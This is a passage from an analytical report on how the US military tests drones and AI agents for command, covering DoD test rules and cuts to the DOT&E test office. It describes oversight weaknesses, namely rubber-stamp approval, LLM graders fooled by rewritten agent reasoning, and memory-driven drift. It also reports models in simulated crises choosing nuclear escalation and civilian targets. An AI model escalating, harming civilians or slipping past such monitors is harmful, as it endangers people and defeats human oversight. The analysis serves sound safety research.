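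That reasoning holds when a failed drone falls harmlessly in a field, but not when it loses its link, keeps going and strikes the wrong vehicle. A hit rate counts both as misses. The Alaska trial exposed nobody outside the test to such a failure. Anduril had another contained failure in 2026, when a rocket motor exploded on a test stand in Mississippi and hurt no one (The Next Web, 2026). The boat trials were less well contained, as a captain ended up in the water and the boats that idled in May became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise.

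People can learn from failures only if someone records and shares them. Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after an 8,000-foot nosedive. Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those hours. Two crashes might be acceptable for an expendable drone in 500 comparable flights but would be alarming in 20. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. The company may share that number with its customers, and it published an account of several failures after reporters asked. It confirmed a motor explosion only after WIRED asked about it.

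Users also need to know that they are part of the experiment. A Ukrainian unit that accepts an unproven drone in an emergency, and keeps another way of doing the job, has made a reasonable choice. But if the maker says the drone is battle-ready, the unit may plan an attack around it and leave soldiers exposed when it gets lost. Chomsky reports that Anduril defends its approach by saying that "an 85 percent solution" today beats a perfect one that arrives too late. But a drone that always works without jamming and never works with it will succeed on 85 percent of flights when the enemy jams 15 percent of them, and on only 40 percent when the enemy jams 60 percent. Soldiers could use such a drone well if they knew that its failures came from jamming.

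Civilians under a drone's flight path cannot consent to its early fielding. Early fielding is hardest to justify to them if software takes over the attack when the signal is lost, because nobody can then correct a mistake.

The argument also depends on having a war to learn from. Taiwan's army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025 and has no enemy jamming them every day. If it waits for combat to reveal their weaknesses, that may happen in the first hours of an invasion, with no time for the revisions that improved Ghost. It can borrow lessons from Ukraine, but Chinese jammers and a fight across the sea may pose different problems. A military at peace has to create these conditions on a range. *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) reports that the US Navy set up a centre in September 2026 to do so, including with degraded or denied communications. The Navy's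 chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, promised that systems that did not work there would be "improved, redirected, or stopped".

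## AI agents in military command: when the tested system is not the one in use

A test range can recreate jamming, but AI agents are harder to test because their behaviour changes while people are using them. These agents are programs built around a language model that pursue a goal through many steps, using databases and other software as tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to the official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the programme builds on Palantir's work for Maven Smart System and on software from Lumbra, a newer company.

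The department says that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but does not specify the tests or what would count as passing them. The Pentagon's manual for AI-enabled systems excludes generative AI, so testers cannot simply follow it. The department's ambitions go beyond offering options. In a January memo reported by The Jerusalem Post, Secretary Pete Hegseth mentioned partly or fully automated campaign planning and execution of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

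Agents are spreading outside this programme too. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that developers are already building, testing or selling agents that combine battlefield data and help to manage battles. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an unnamed defence official, not directly involved in Agent Network, said that many offices were deploying agents and letting staff build their own. The official said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

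### Sound evidence that supports the wrong conclusion

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses the assurance case to examine how far existing test methods can support a promise like the one made for Agent Network. An assurance case needs claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence still supports the claims once the system is in use.

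In an invented example, the claim is that an agent proposes sound unit movements during a fast battle. The evidence is a March exercise in which experienced officers judged 470 of its 500 proposals sound. The argument is that the agent, its information and the pace of events in March were close enough to those of the battle for the result to apply. By June the agent has stored three months of memories, and technicians have connected two new data feeds. The March result is still true, but the argument for applying it to the battle is now much weaker.

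Richard and colleagues' central point is that a programme can make reasonable claims, run every required test and report the results honestly, yet commanders may still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in use. In the Patriot and Maven cases, people lacked information about particular conditions, but a report on an agent could list every test condition and still mislead readers because the system has since changed.

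### Eight things that testers take for granted

To find out what current testing methods depend on, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if the document made clear what the practice examined, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They drew eight assumptions, in four groups, from the descriptions of the methods.

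| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, and a sample can represent each class | It puts together new sequences of actions, and similar-looking ones can have very different effects |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It selects its own sources as it runs |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | Its set of tools, databases and helper agents grows after the test |
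| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variations affect every later step, and memory can link one trial to the next |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Each agent works from text that another agent has just generated |
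| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | It can act faster, and through more agents, than one person can follow |

Grouping behaviours into classes can hide important differences between them, as an example from the study shows. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force attacks. A conventional test plan might class both as "unit reassignments" and check only one, although the second would expose the main force at its most vulnerable moment.

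Dependence between trials makes test results look more certain than they are. A standard formula gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information:

n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of trials and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 trials. If the trials are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 83 to 94 percent. If the agent keeps its memory from trial to trial and the correlation is 0.1, the 100 trials give only about as much information as 9 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 58 to 98 percent. Wiping the memory before each trial would remove this source of correlation, but the testers would then be measuring an agent without the memory it has in service.

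Delegation creates errors that no test of a single agent can find. In another of the study's examples, a planning system assigns one agent to model supplies, a second to model strikes and a third to model intelligence collection. Each returns a workable plan, but the plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs less than 3 percent of the time when attacking either of two AI models alone, but 43 percent of the time when combining them. They acknowledge that the experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than the use of a command system, so it shows that such failures are possible but doesn't measure how often a military staff would encounter them.

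### A picture inherited at the change of watch

One of the study's command vignettes takes place in a group of warships. An agent uses radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports to maintain the common operating picture, a shared display of what is at sea and in the air. It decides which sources to query to fill gaps. A large part of the system's value is that the relieving officer takes over an up-to-date picture when the watch changes.

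However, the agent also passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from the observations. Suppose it inferred at midnight that a silent contact was a supply ship, and later used that inference to interpret the movements of two other vessels. The officer who arrives at four in the morning sees three labelled ships and cannot tell that all three labels depend on one guess.

The agent has stored inferences since it was tested, and these now affect what it does. But no one has installed new software, so the records show the same approved version and nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory in its tested state would keep the test evidence valid, but it would remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted. A more practical remedy is to label each stored item with its source and time, so an officer can separate sightings from guesses. Richard and colleagues found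 that developers rarely record this information.

### The officer who approves everything

The other vignette concerns an agent that tracks which units are available across a theatre of war and keeps proposing new tasks for them. An officer must approve each proposal, and has the least time to intervene during the most intense fighting. The number of proposals depends on how fast the agent produces them, not on how many the staff can examine. At 120 an hour, for instance, one officer would have 30 seconds for each.

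The approval rate rises if the officer starts to approve proposals by habit, but also if the agent gets better, so a high rate is weak evidence of how carefully anyone is checking. When 2 in 100 proposals are bad, an officer who catches every bad one approves 98 percent, while one who reads nothing approves 100 percent. If developers cut the bad proposals to 1 in 1,000, the two rates become 99.9 and 100 percent, which would be indistinguishable in a short exercise.

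Once officers approve nearly everything the agent proposes, the agent in effect makes the decisions, even though a person still formally authorises each one. This arrangement would still satisfy the wording of the Agent Network promise. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to count rejections and record the reasons. Officers would rarely reject proposals from a very reliable agent, so exercise staff could add some they know to be bad and see how many the officers catch. Automation bias, which also affected Patriot crews, is a reason to expect that officers would miss some.

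### Claims that tests can still support

The study argues that the evidence can support claims narrower than "this system works", provided the methods behind those claims mature. It does not conclude that agents are untestable.

Testers can limit their claims about a system to a defined mission. Developers of driverless cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a vehicle, and sample test scenarios from within those limits. A military equivalent might cover an agent that proposes supply routes for one brigade, uses four named databases, and keeps no memory from one day to the next. Such limits are harder to draw in war because an enemy will try to push the system outside them.

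Within those limits, testers can judge an agent's whole course of action, not just its final answer. An agent may produce a good plan after consulting an outdated database or sending an order it had no authority to send. Checking every step takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly have another language model grade the record. Richard and colleagues warn that such graders are easy to manipulate. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's recorded reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false positives by up to 90 percent. The researchers consider these graders better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certifying a system.

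A separate program can enforce some limits while the agent is running. It checks each action before the model's output becomes a command to another system, and blocks those that break a rule. Such a program could enforce "Do not move a screening unit without the commander's authorisation", but "act within the commander's intent" is too vague for it to check. Armed forces already use related safeguards against suspicious software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that monitoring tools in a test of the Army's new command platform detected an application behaving unusually and quarantined it automatically. This is encouraging, but one success does not show how many problems such tools miss, and an agent that slowly shifts its priorities may never look unusual.

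Testers can also measure how much an agent's behavior varies by repeating a task with the same model, tools and starting memory. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly replicates an earlier wargame among eight simulated nations and describes running each simulation ten times to allow for randomness. Ten runs can reveal common failures but are likely to miss rare ones. Even if all ten go well, the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 percent at the same confidence level, testers would need about 300 independent runs without a failure.

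### Evidence with an expiry date

Because an agent changes in service, Richard and colleagues think the responsible authority has to keep renewing its decision to field it. They propose attaching expiry conditions to the evidence, such as a fixed date, a new tool, a change in the team of agents or a measured shift in behaviour. The authority could also approve a narrow range of modifications in advance, as American regulators do for medical devices, so that small updates don't invalidate all the evidence.

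Staff can detect a shift by keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed its tests. They periodically give the copy a sample of real mission inputs and compare its output with that of the system in service. A difference would show that accumulated memory had changed the system's behaviour, but not whether the change was an improvement. Small changes take many runs to detect. If the two versions were run on separate sets of inputs, staff would need about 430 runs of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent. Giving both versions the same inputs can reduce that number.

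Some uncertainty will remain, and the study recommends assigning someone responsibility for it. For the warships, the approving authority might record that no one knows how the agent's error rate changes after 30 days at sea, and make a particular officer responsible for that gap. The approval would lapse on day 30 unless the officer obtained new evidence or formally accepted the risk. A commander in the middle of a battle might reasonably keep using the system after that, but could no longer treat the old results as current. Richard and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new test or a withdrawal.

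### Weaknesses of the study

Richard and colleagues base all of this on a literature review and interviews. They tested no agents, and mostly inferred the strain on existing methods from descriptions of those methods and of agents. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and no one has validated them in military command. They selected interviewees through personal relationships, so the interviews may not represent the wider profession. They worked from public documents and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

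The study explains why agents are hard to supervise but does not assess methods for testing whether officers can supervise them, which is its most important omission. It leaves these methods out because they involve experiments on people, which the 240 practices do not cover, and because no one can judge whether an officer trusts a system appropriately before measuring how the system behaves. These are fair reasons for limiting a paper, but the omission matters because human judgement is the main safeguard in the Agent Network announcement.

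One reasonable objection to the study's premise is that human staffs also vary, remember and delegate, yet armies rely on them without dividing their behaviour into classes. But armies have long experience of how officers fail, and they can mix people with different backgrounds in one staff. Agents built on the same language model may all make the same mistake at once, which is why the study suggests buying from more than one supplier. Developers can also switch off memory, fix the list of tools or forbid delegation. Each restriction would make the older test methods more informative, though it is unclear how much usefulness the armed forces would give up.

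### Experiments with language models in simulated conflicts

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 supply some of the missing evidence, though none tested a fielded military agent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Payne scored their actions on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median peak score for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175, which is nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

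An evaluator who ran only the open-ended games would have reported that GPT-5.2 was restrained. The early turns of a deadline game could also mislead an evaluator. In one such game, the model acted with relative restraint for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign on turn 19. A random accident built into the simulation turned that campaign into all-out war.

The sample is small. Payne's percentages fit one case in six without a deadline and eight in eight with one, counting both sides when the model played itself. The deadlines also came with different crisis scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two. The effect did not appear in every model, since Claude Sonnet 4 had a median peak of about 850 both with and without a deadline.

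Behaviour can also shift as a simulation goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acting for the nations involved. All three models selected civilian objects as targets. Across the models, the average score for tolerated civilian harm rose 68 percent, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped early would have understated the danger. Results also varied by model. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the differences show why an agent's test evidence should be reviewed when its underlying model is replaced.

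A system may change even before it reaches the field. To run a language model on a portable computer, engineers often compress it by storing its numbers less precisely. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and measured how often their recommendations complied with the laws of war. It then retested the three smallest models after compression.

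| Model | Compliance at 16-bit precision | At 8-bit | At 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

Even before compression, these models performed too poorly for any sensible commander to use them for this task. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, reached 92 percent, but Li and colleagues did not test it in compressed form. Better systems also need to be tested in the version that soldiers will use. Conditions affected the large models too. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.94 for decision quality in open terrain and 0.80 in cities. Three language models did the scoring, using checklists written by experts in military law. All three were also among the models tested, so they may have favoured their own answers.

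*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent experiment and the closest to ordinary staff work. It gave twenty models packets of ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and had them write a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before proposing a plan. Military planners had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them. Across all the models, about 60 percent of the failures were omissions. Commanders would find these omissions hard to spot for the same reason that they cannot spot a missing condition in a test report.

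The models also made three to five of the listed mistakes in each brief. In the part of the analysis that states the known facts, they fell into 44 percent of the traps, which included treating an unconfirmed report as established. That mistake is similar to the error in the warship example, where guesses were treated as observations. Human graders agreed less about these mistakes than about omissions, so the exact rate is uncertain. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by human staffs for comparison, so 62 percent could be worse or better than what an overworked staff would produce.

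The safety filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief the model wrote for one scenario and four of five for another, in mid-sentence and without explanation. On the scenarios where it could finish, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5. A staff that had tested it only on the other eight scenarios would have had no warning that its briefs might be cut off.

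## What US rules require of testers, and the cuts to the office that checks them

US test rules require much of what was missing in the earlier cases. Testers must recreate wartime conditions, withhold some data from developers, and explain why a system should work in situations where it hasn't been tested. The rules require far less of the test report. They also depend on DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to check testing of the largest programmes. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's civilian positions by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, depending on how they are counted.

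### Realistic tests, adaptive enemies and waivers

DoD Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version calls for tests that show a weapon working as expected in realistic environments, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. A few flights on a clear day would not satisfy it. If the enemy might hide tanks under netting, then switch to smoke because it works better, testers need to test the weapon against both.

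Under the directive, senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, though not the legal review. Testing is still required after a waiver, but it goes ahead without review by senior officials who might have asked which conditions the tests left out, and haste makes such omissions more likely. The argument for allowing waivers is similar to the one for sending untried drones to Ukraine, since delay can also lead to deaths.

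### Test data that developers have not seen

The Department of Defense gives testers more detailed procedures in Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024. The manual covers AI software as well as weapons and divides a model's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it is learning and tuning its settings | Yes |
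| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how it will perform in operations | No |

Even honest developers who know the test images can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. The score is then a poor guide to how the model will do on other images. The independent set therefore may not share any examples with the other three. It has to represent real operations, use existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for faulty inputs. It must also contain examples unlike the training data, to test whether the model copes with changing conditions. The overhead images that exposed the weakness of the Air Force's missile-recognition algorithm were unlike its training data.

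A tester could follow these rules and still learn little, because the manual does not specify how many unfamiliar examples are enough. If only 100 of 5,000 images show unfamiliar conditions, a model that is right on 95 percent of the others scores 93 percent overall even if it fails on every unfamiliar one. The ban on shared examples also allows near-duplicates. Two video frames taken a second apart count as different examples but show almost the same scene, so training a model on one and testing it on the other is nearly the same as reusing an example. Separating the data by flight, place or season would be much stricter.

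The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment, which would expose such weaknesses. It offers these measures as examples and sets no minimum for either. The independent set may be partly or wholly artificial, although test plans must identify which data are real.

### Justifying performance across the whole operational space

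Testers must also define the "operational space", collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. That space is wider than the tested envelope, so the rationale must cover conditions they did not test.

For a drone that recognises vehicles, testers might start with four kinds of weather, three levels of light, two viewing angles, and jamming on or off, which makes 48 combinations. If they have flown 12, they need to explain why their results apply to the other 36. They could argue that jamming cannot affect a recognition model that runs entirely on the drone, so jammed and unjammed flights can be treated alike when assessing recognition. Arguing that good results in rain carry over to snow would be much harder, because no theory of learned software links the two.

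The manual sets no standard for how strong this rationale must be, so either a sentence of engineering judgement or a thorough simulation could qualify. Still, whoever writes the rationale must first list the untested combinations, and others can then challenge the written argument.

Several other duties address failures in the earlier cases. Operational tests have to examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers also have to evaluate the instructions given to users. According to Hawley, no test in the years before the Patriot shootdowns checked whether crews could compensate for the system's known classification errors. If engineers compress a model to fit on smaller hardware, the evaluation has to consider the effect, which was severe for the small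 language models in the WARBENCH experiment. The test strategy must also include a plan to monitor the system for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

### Model cards and the one-sentence rule on reports

The manual's best tool for telling people about a model's limits is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. By the manual's definition, it gives measured results in a variety of conditions relevant to the model's intended use. The snow figure would have belonged in a card for Maven's recognition models. A data card explains where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what it is meant for. Someone who reads that every image came from a desert in summer can guess that a model trained on them may perform worse in snow.

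The manual requires the test strategy to contain model cards that inform "stakeholders", but it does not require that the units using the system receive them. The programme draws up the strategy before the operational test, so a card may record what developers knew at the start and never include what the test found.

Manual 5000.101 has one sentence on test reports, which directs test organisations to follow two other documents. The first, the Department of Defense's software manual *DoDM 5000.96* (2024), directs them to report in accordance with the second and adds that they should streamline reports to keep up with the pace of software development. They may draw on data dashboards and combine several automated tests in one report. That makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, but combining tests can easily hide poor performance in one condition by averaging it with results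 from others.

A single sentence in Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), lists what a report must include: the test conditions, the method of collecting data, the limitations of the test, the data, any simulation results, the evaluation and recommendations. It does not explicitly require a list of untested conditions or separate results for each tested condition.

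Suppose testers fly the recognition drone over Arizona in May. They could report the conditions as "desert, clear", the limitation as "restricted range time" and the accuracy as 93 percent. An evaluator could defend this report as compliant, but a commander in Norway could not tell from it whether anyone had considered snow.

Under a stricter reading of the instruction, that report would be unacceptable. Operational tests are supposed to cover the full range of natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes, and each test plan must state its limitations and how they are likely to affect the evaluation. If the Army might use the drone in Norway, the absence of snow is clearly a limitation. But someone has to insist on that reading, and DOT&E does so for programmes on its oversight list. The office approves the test plan before testing begins and must agree to later changes.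 If testers lose required data or never gather them, the test does not count as complete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. A programme manager who cancels a week of snow trials therefore has to explain the decision to DOT&E. Programmes off the list do not have this outside check.

### What the manual excludes and what changed in 2026

Besides generative AI, Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Pentagon plans to extend the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. The exclusion is an open admission that existing methods fall short, and Richard and colleagues also found them poorly suited to agents, but it leaves out some of the systems that are spreading fastest. These systems must still be tested under Instruction 5000.98, which covers everything the department buys through its acquisition system. However, their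 testers are exempt from the manual's specific duties on hidden data, operational space and model cards. The boundary of the exclusion is also unclear, because the manual requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as a fault in generated content.

Testers now apply these rules under the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says the strategy sets new development timelines and calls for judging AI by its effect on missions. The strategy also changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", the department's approach to lawful and trustworthy AI, which now includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

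GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) made 13 recommendations. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its department-wide test policies by the end of the year, while the Army and Navy were mostly aiming for the end of 2027. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees told Hegseth on 12 August that the department and the services had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

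Even if the Pentagon adopted all of GAO's recommendations, they would not fix the reporting clause, because none would make evaluators list the conditions that nobody tested. GAO wants the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test in repeated cycles and get continuing feedback from users. Earlier involvement could help testers plan for a missing condition, and user feedback could reveal one they forgot.

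### What ten answers can show

Rules matter less if developers do not apply them. For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said its requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

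The six who had identified risks may be the best news, because a team that has looked for risks and written them down is doing what the manual calls for. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other four said they had not identified any. Their projects may have been harmless or at an early stage, or nobody may have looked. A test report that lists no risks is ambiguous in the same way.

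A mismatch with the tenets also does not prove that a project broke a rule. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that a memo is not a department instruction. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because Manual 5000.101, which requires a monitoring plan in the test strategy, was already in force when GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025. Either the three projects fell outside the manual, or they had no strategy yet, or the officials did not know what it contained. The second explanation is plausible because some projects were in early stages.

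Ten answers can establish that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The Pentagon had 378 reported AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO looked at fewer than 3 percent of them. GAO did not choose the ten at random, and it cautioned that they do not represent the department. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, though GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026. The answers do not show whether any of the ten projects had a test report that named untested conditions.

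The review's findings about staff and meetings do not depend on the sample. The division that promotes Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect it to grow. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four of the surveyed organisations said collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on both points but had not carried them out by 22 October.

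### How many people the test office lost

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in use, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam, and over poor test results for the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so programme managers cannot overrule its findings.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut any function that was redundant or not required by law. The order left it with 30 civilian positions and ended its contractor support within seven days. Published accounts agree on the 30 but not on the number before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 positions, of which 106 were filled. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) lists the authorised civilian positions by area, and they add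 up to 89.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The most likely explanation for the missing 37 positions is that the table follows the office's new structure. Military Times (2026) reported that the reorganisation eliminated two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Neither has its own row in the table. The table has a May 2025 figure for the space and strategic area, which the reorganisation created, so GAO must have moved some of the old positions into new categories. It may have left out the rest. The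 appendix does not explain the difference, so this is an inference.

The percentage cut depends on the starting point. A reduction to 30 is a cut of 76 percent from the 126 authorised positions, 72 percent from the 106 filled ones and 66 percent from the total of 89 in GAO's table for May 2025. The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025 and was still at 45 in January 2026, about half of GAO's May total and a little over a third of the authorised positions.

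The recovery was uneven. The cyber team is nearly back to its old size, but land warfare has 5 positions, down from 19. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", which is the danger of an incomplete report. One gap was in electronic warfare. A reviewer from another field may accept "tested under jamming" without asking, as a specialist would, how strong the jammers were and how far away they stood.

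The cuts also disrupted access to the office's test data for about two months, because the contractor that kept the data, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had its work for the office ended. Hegseth's order also abolished the positions of the senior civilian deputies, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals. Their rank had helped them get the military services to listen. Their duties went to lower-ranking officers, who took them on in addition to their existing jobs.

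### Fewer programmes on the list

According to GAO's table, DOT&E's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90, which would leave only 83. The article seems to have mistaken the total after the removals for the total before them.

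Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, had merged with others or the Pentagon had cancelled them. In other cases DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to watch a programme, but the totals do not show how many of those decisions it would have made with a full staff. Lawmakers asked Hegseth about this in their August letter.

The strain on the office would be more apparent if its list of programmes had not been shortened. According to GAO's table, the office had about three programmes for each civilian position before the cuts. It now has 45 positions and 173 programmes, or 3.8 per position, and would have 5.9 per position if the list had stayed at 265. These ratios include administrative staff but exclude military personnel and contractors, so they are only a rough guide to workload.

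The list also covers few of the programmes on the fast "middle tier" pathway. In February 2026 it included 15 of roughly 110, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The other 95 or so may still undergo tests, since Instruction 5000.98 applies to this pathway too, but DOT&E does not approve their test plans or independently assess the results. Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the pathway to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests, but GAO did not report that any service had done so.

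GAO also reported no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed. The staff cuts had been in place for only about a year when GAO published, so it was early for such a case to appear, and undocumented faults are hard to count. The effect of the cuts on weapons remains unproven.

A full-strength office would not have guaranteed safety either, since DOT&E had already existed for twenty years at the time of the Patriot shootdowns.

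### The argument from savings

In his memo, Hegseth estimated that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year and said it would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The system does duplicate work, since under Instruction 5000.98 the service's own test agency and DOT&E each analyse the same test data.

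But the second analysis is useful because DOT&E does not belong to the service that wants the weapon. The best measure of its value would be how often the office reached a different conclusion and was right. Neither the published extracts from Hegseth's memo nor the lawmakers' letter includes that figure. A saving of $300 million a year comes to about $1.1 million for each of the 265 programmes on the old list. A single fault that cost $300 million to repair after production would cancel a year's savings, and according to the instruction, redesign is more affordable when testers find problems early.

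The savings estimate also has no public basis. Lawmakers asked Hegseth in August who had calculated it and how. They wrote that as of May 2026 the department had given no justification for the reorganisation, and DOT&E had missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the cuts affected testing. The cuts may have removed some waste, but without that analysis nobody outside the department can tell how much.

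### The argument from speed

Hegseth's stronger reason is speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as Military Times reported. In other words, he wants the Pentagon to accept more failed or imperfect programmes so that troops do not face an enemy without the weapons they need. In January 2026 he argued that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

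The rules do slow testing down. A programme on DOT&E's list normally has to submit its test plan at least 30 days before the test, though the parties can agree on a different schedule. Ukrainian makers who revise their drones every two weeks would produce two new versions in that time. GAO's 2025 report also supports part of Hegseth's complaint, finding that the Pentagon's test policies for its most expensive programmes largely lacked the early, repeated testing that helps leading companies bring complex products to market quickly.

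GAO's remedy, however, is to involve testers from the start, when changes cost less. Testers then need time to attend early meetings and enough knowledge of the field to be useful there. This will be harder for an office with half its former positions or fewer. If the remaining staff have too many plans to approve, approvals may also take longer, so the cuts will reliably speed up a programme only if that programme also escapes review.

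Trading one kind of risk for the other also works only while the two stay separate. If a programme skips its jamming trials to save three months, the Pentagon has accepted acquisition risk in Hegseth's sense. If the drones then go to a unit that faces jamming, the unit bears that risk in battle. The test report should at least warn the unit that the drones weren't tested against jamming.

Writing "not tested under jamming" in a report takes a minute. Even when urgency justifies fielding a system tested in a narrow range of conditions, it does not justify leaving people unaware of how narrow that range is. The faster the Pentagon fields weapons, the more untested conditions testers will have to report.

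### Secrecy towards the public, Congress and users

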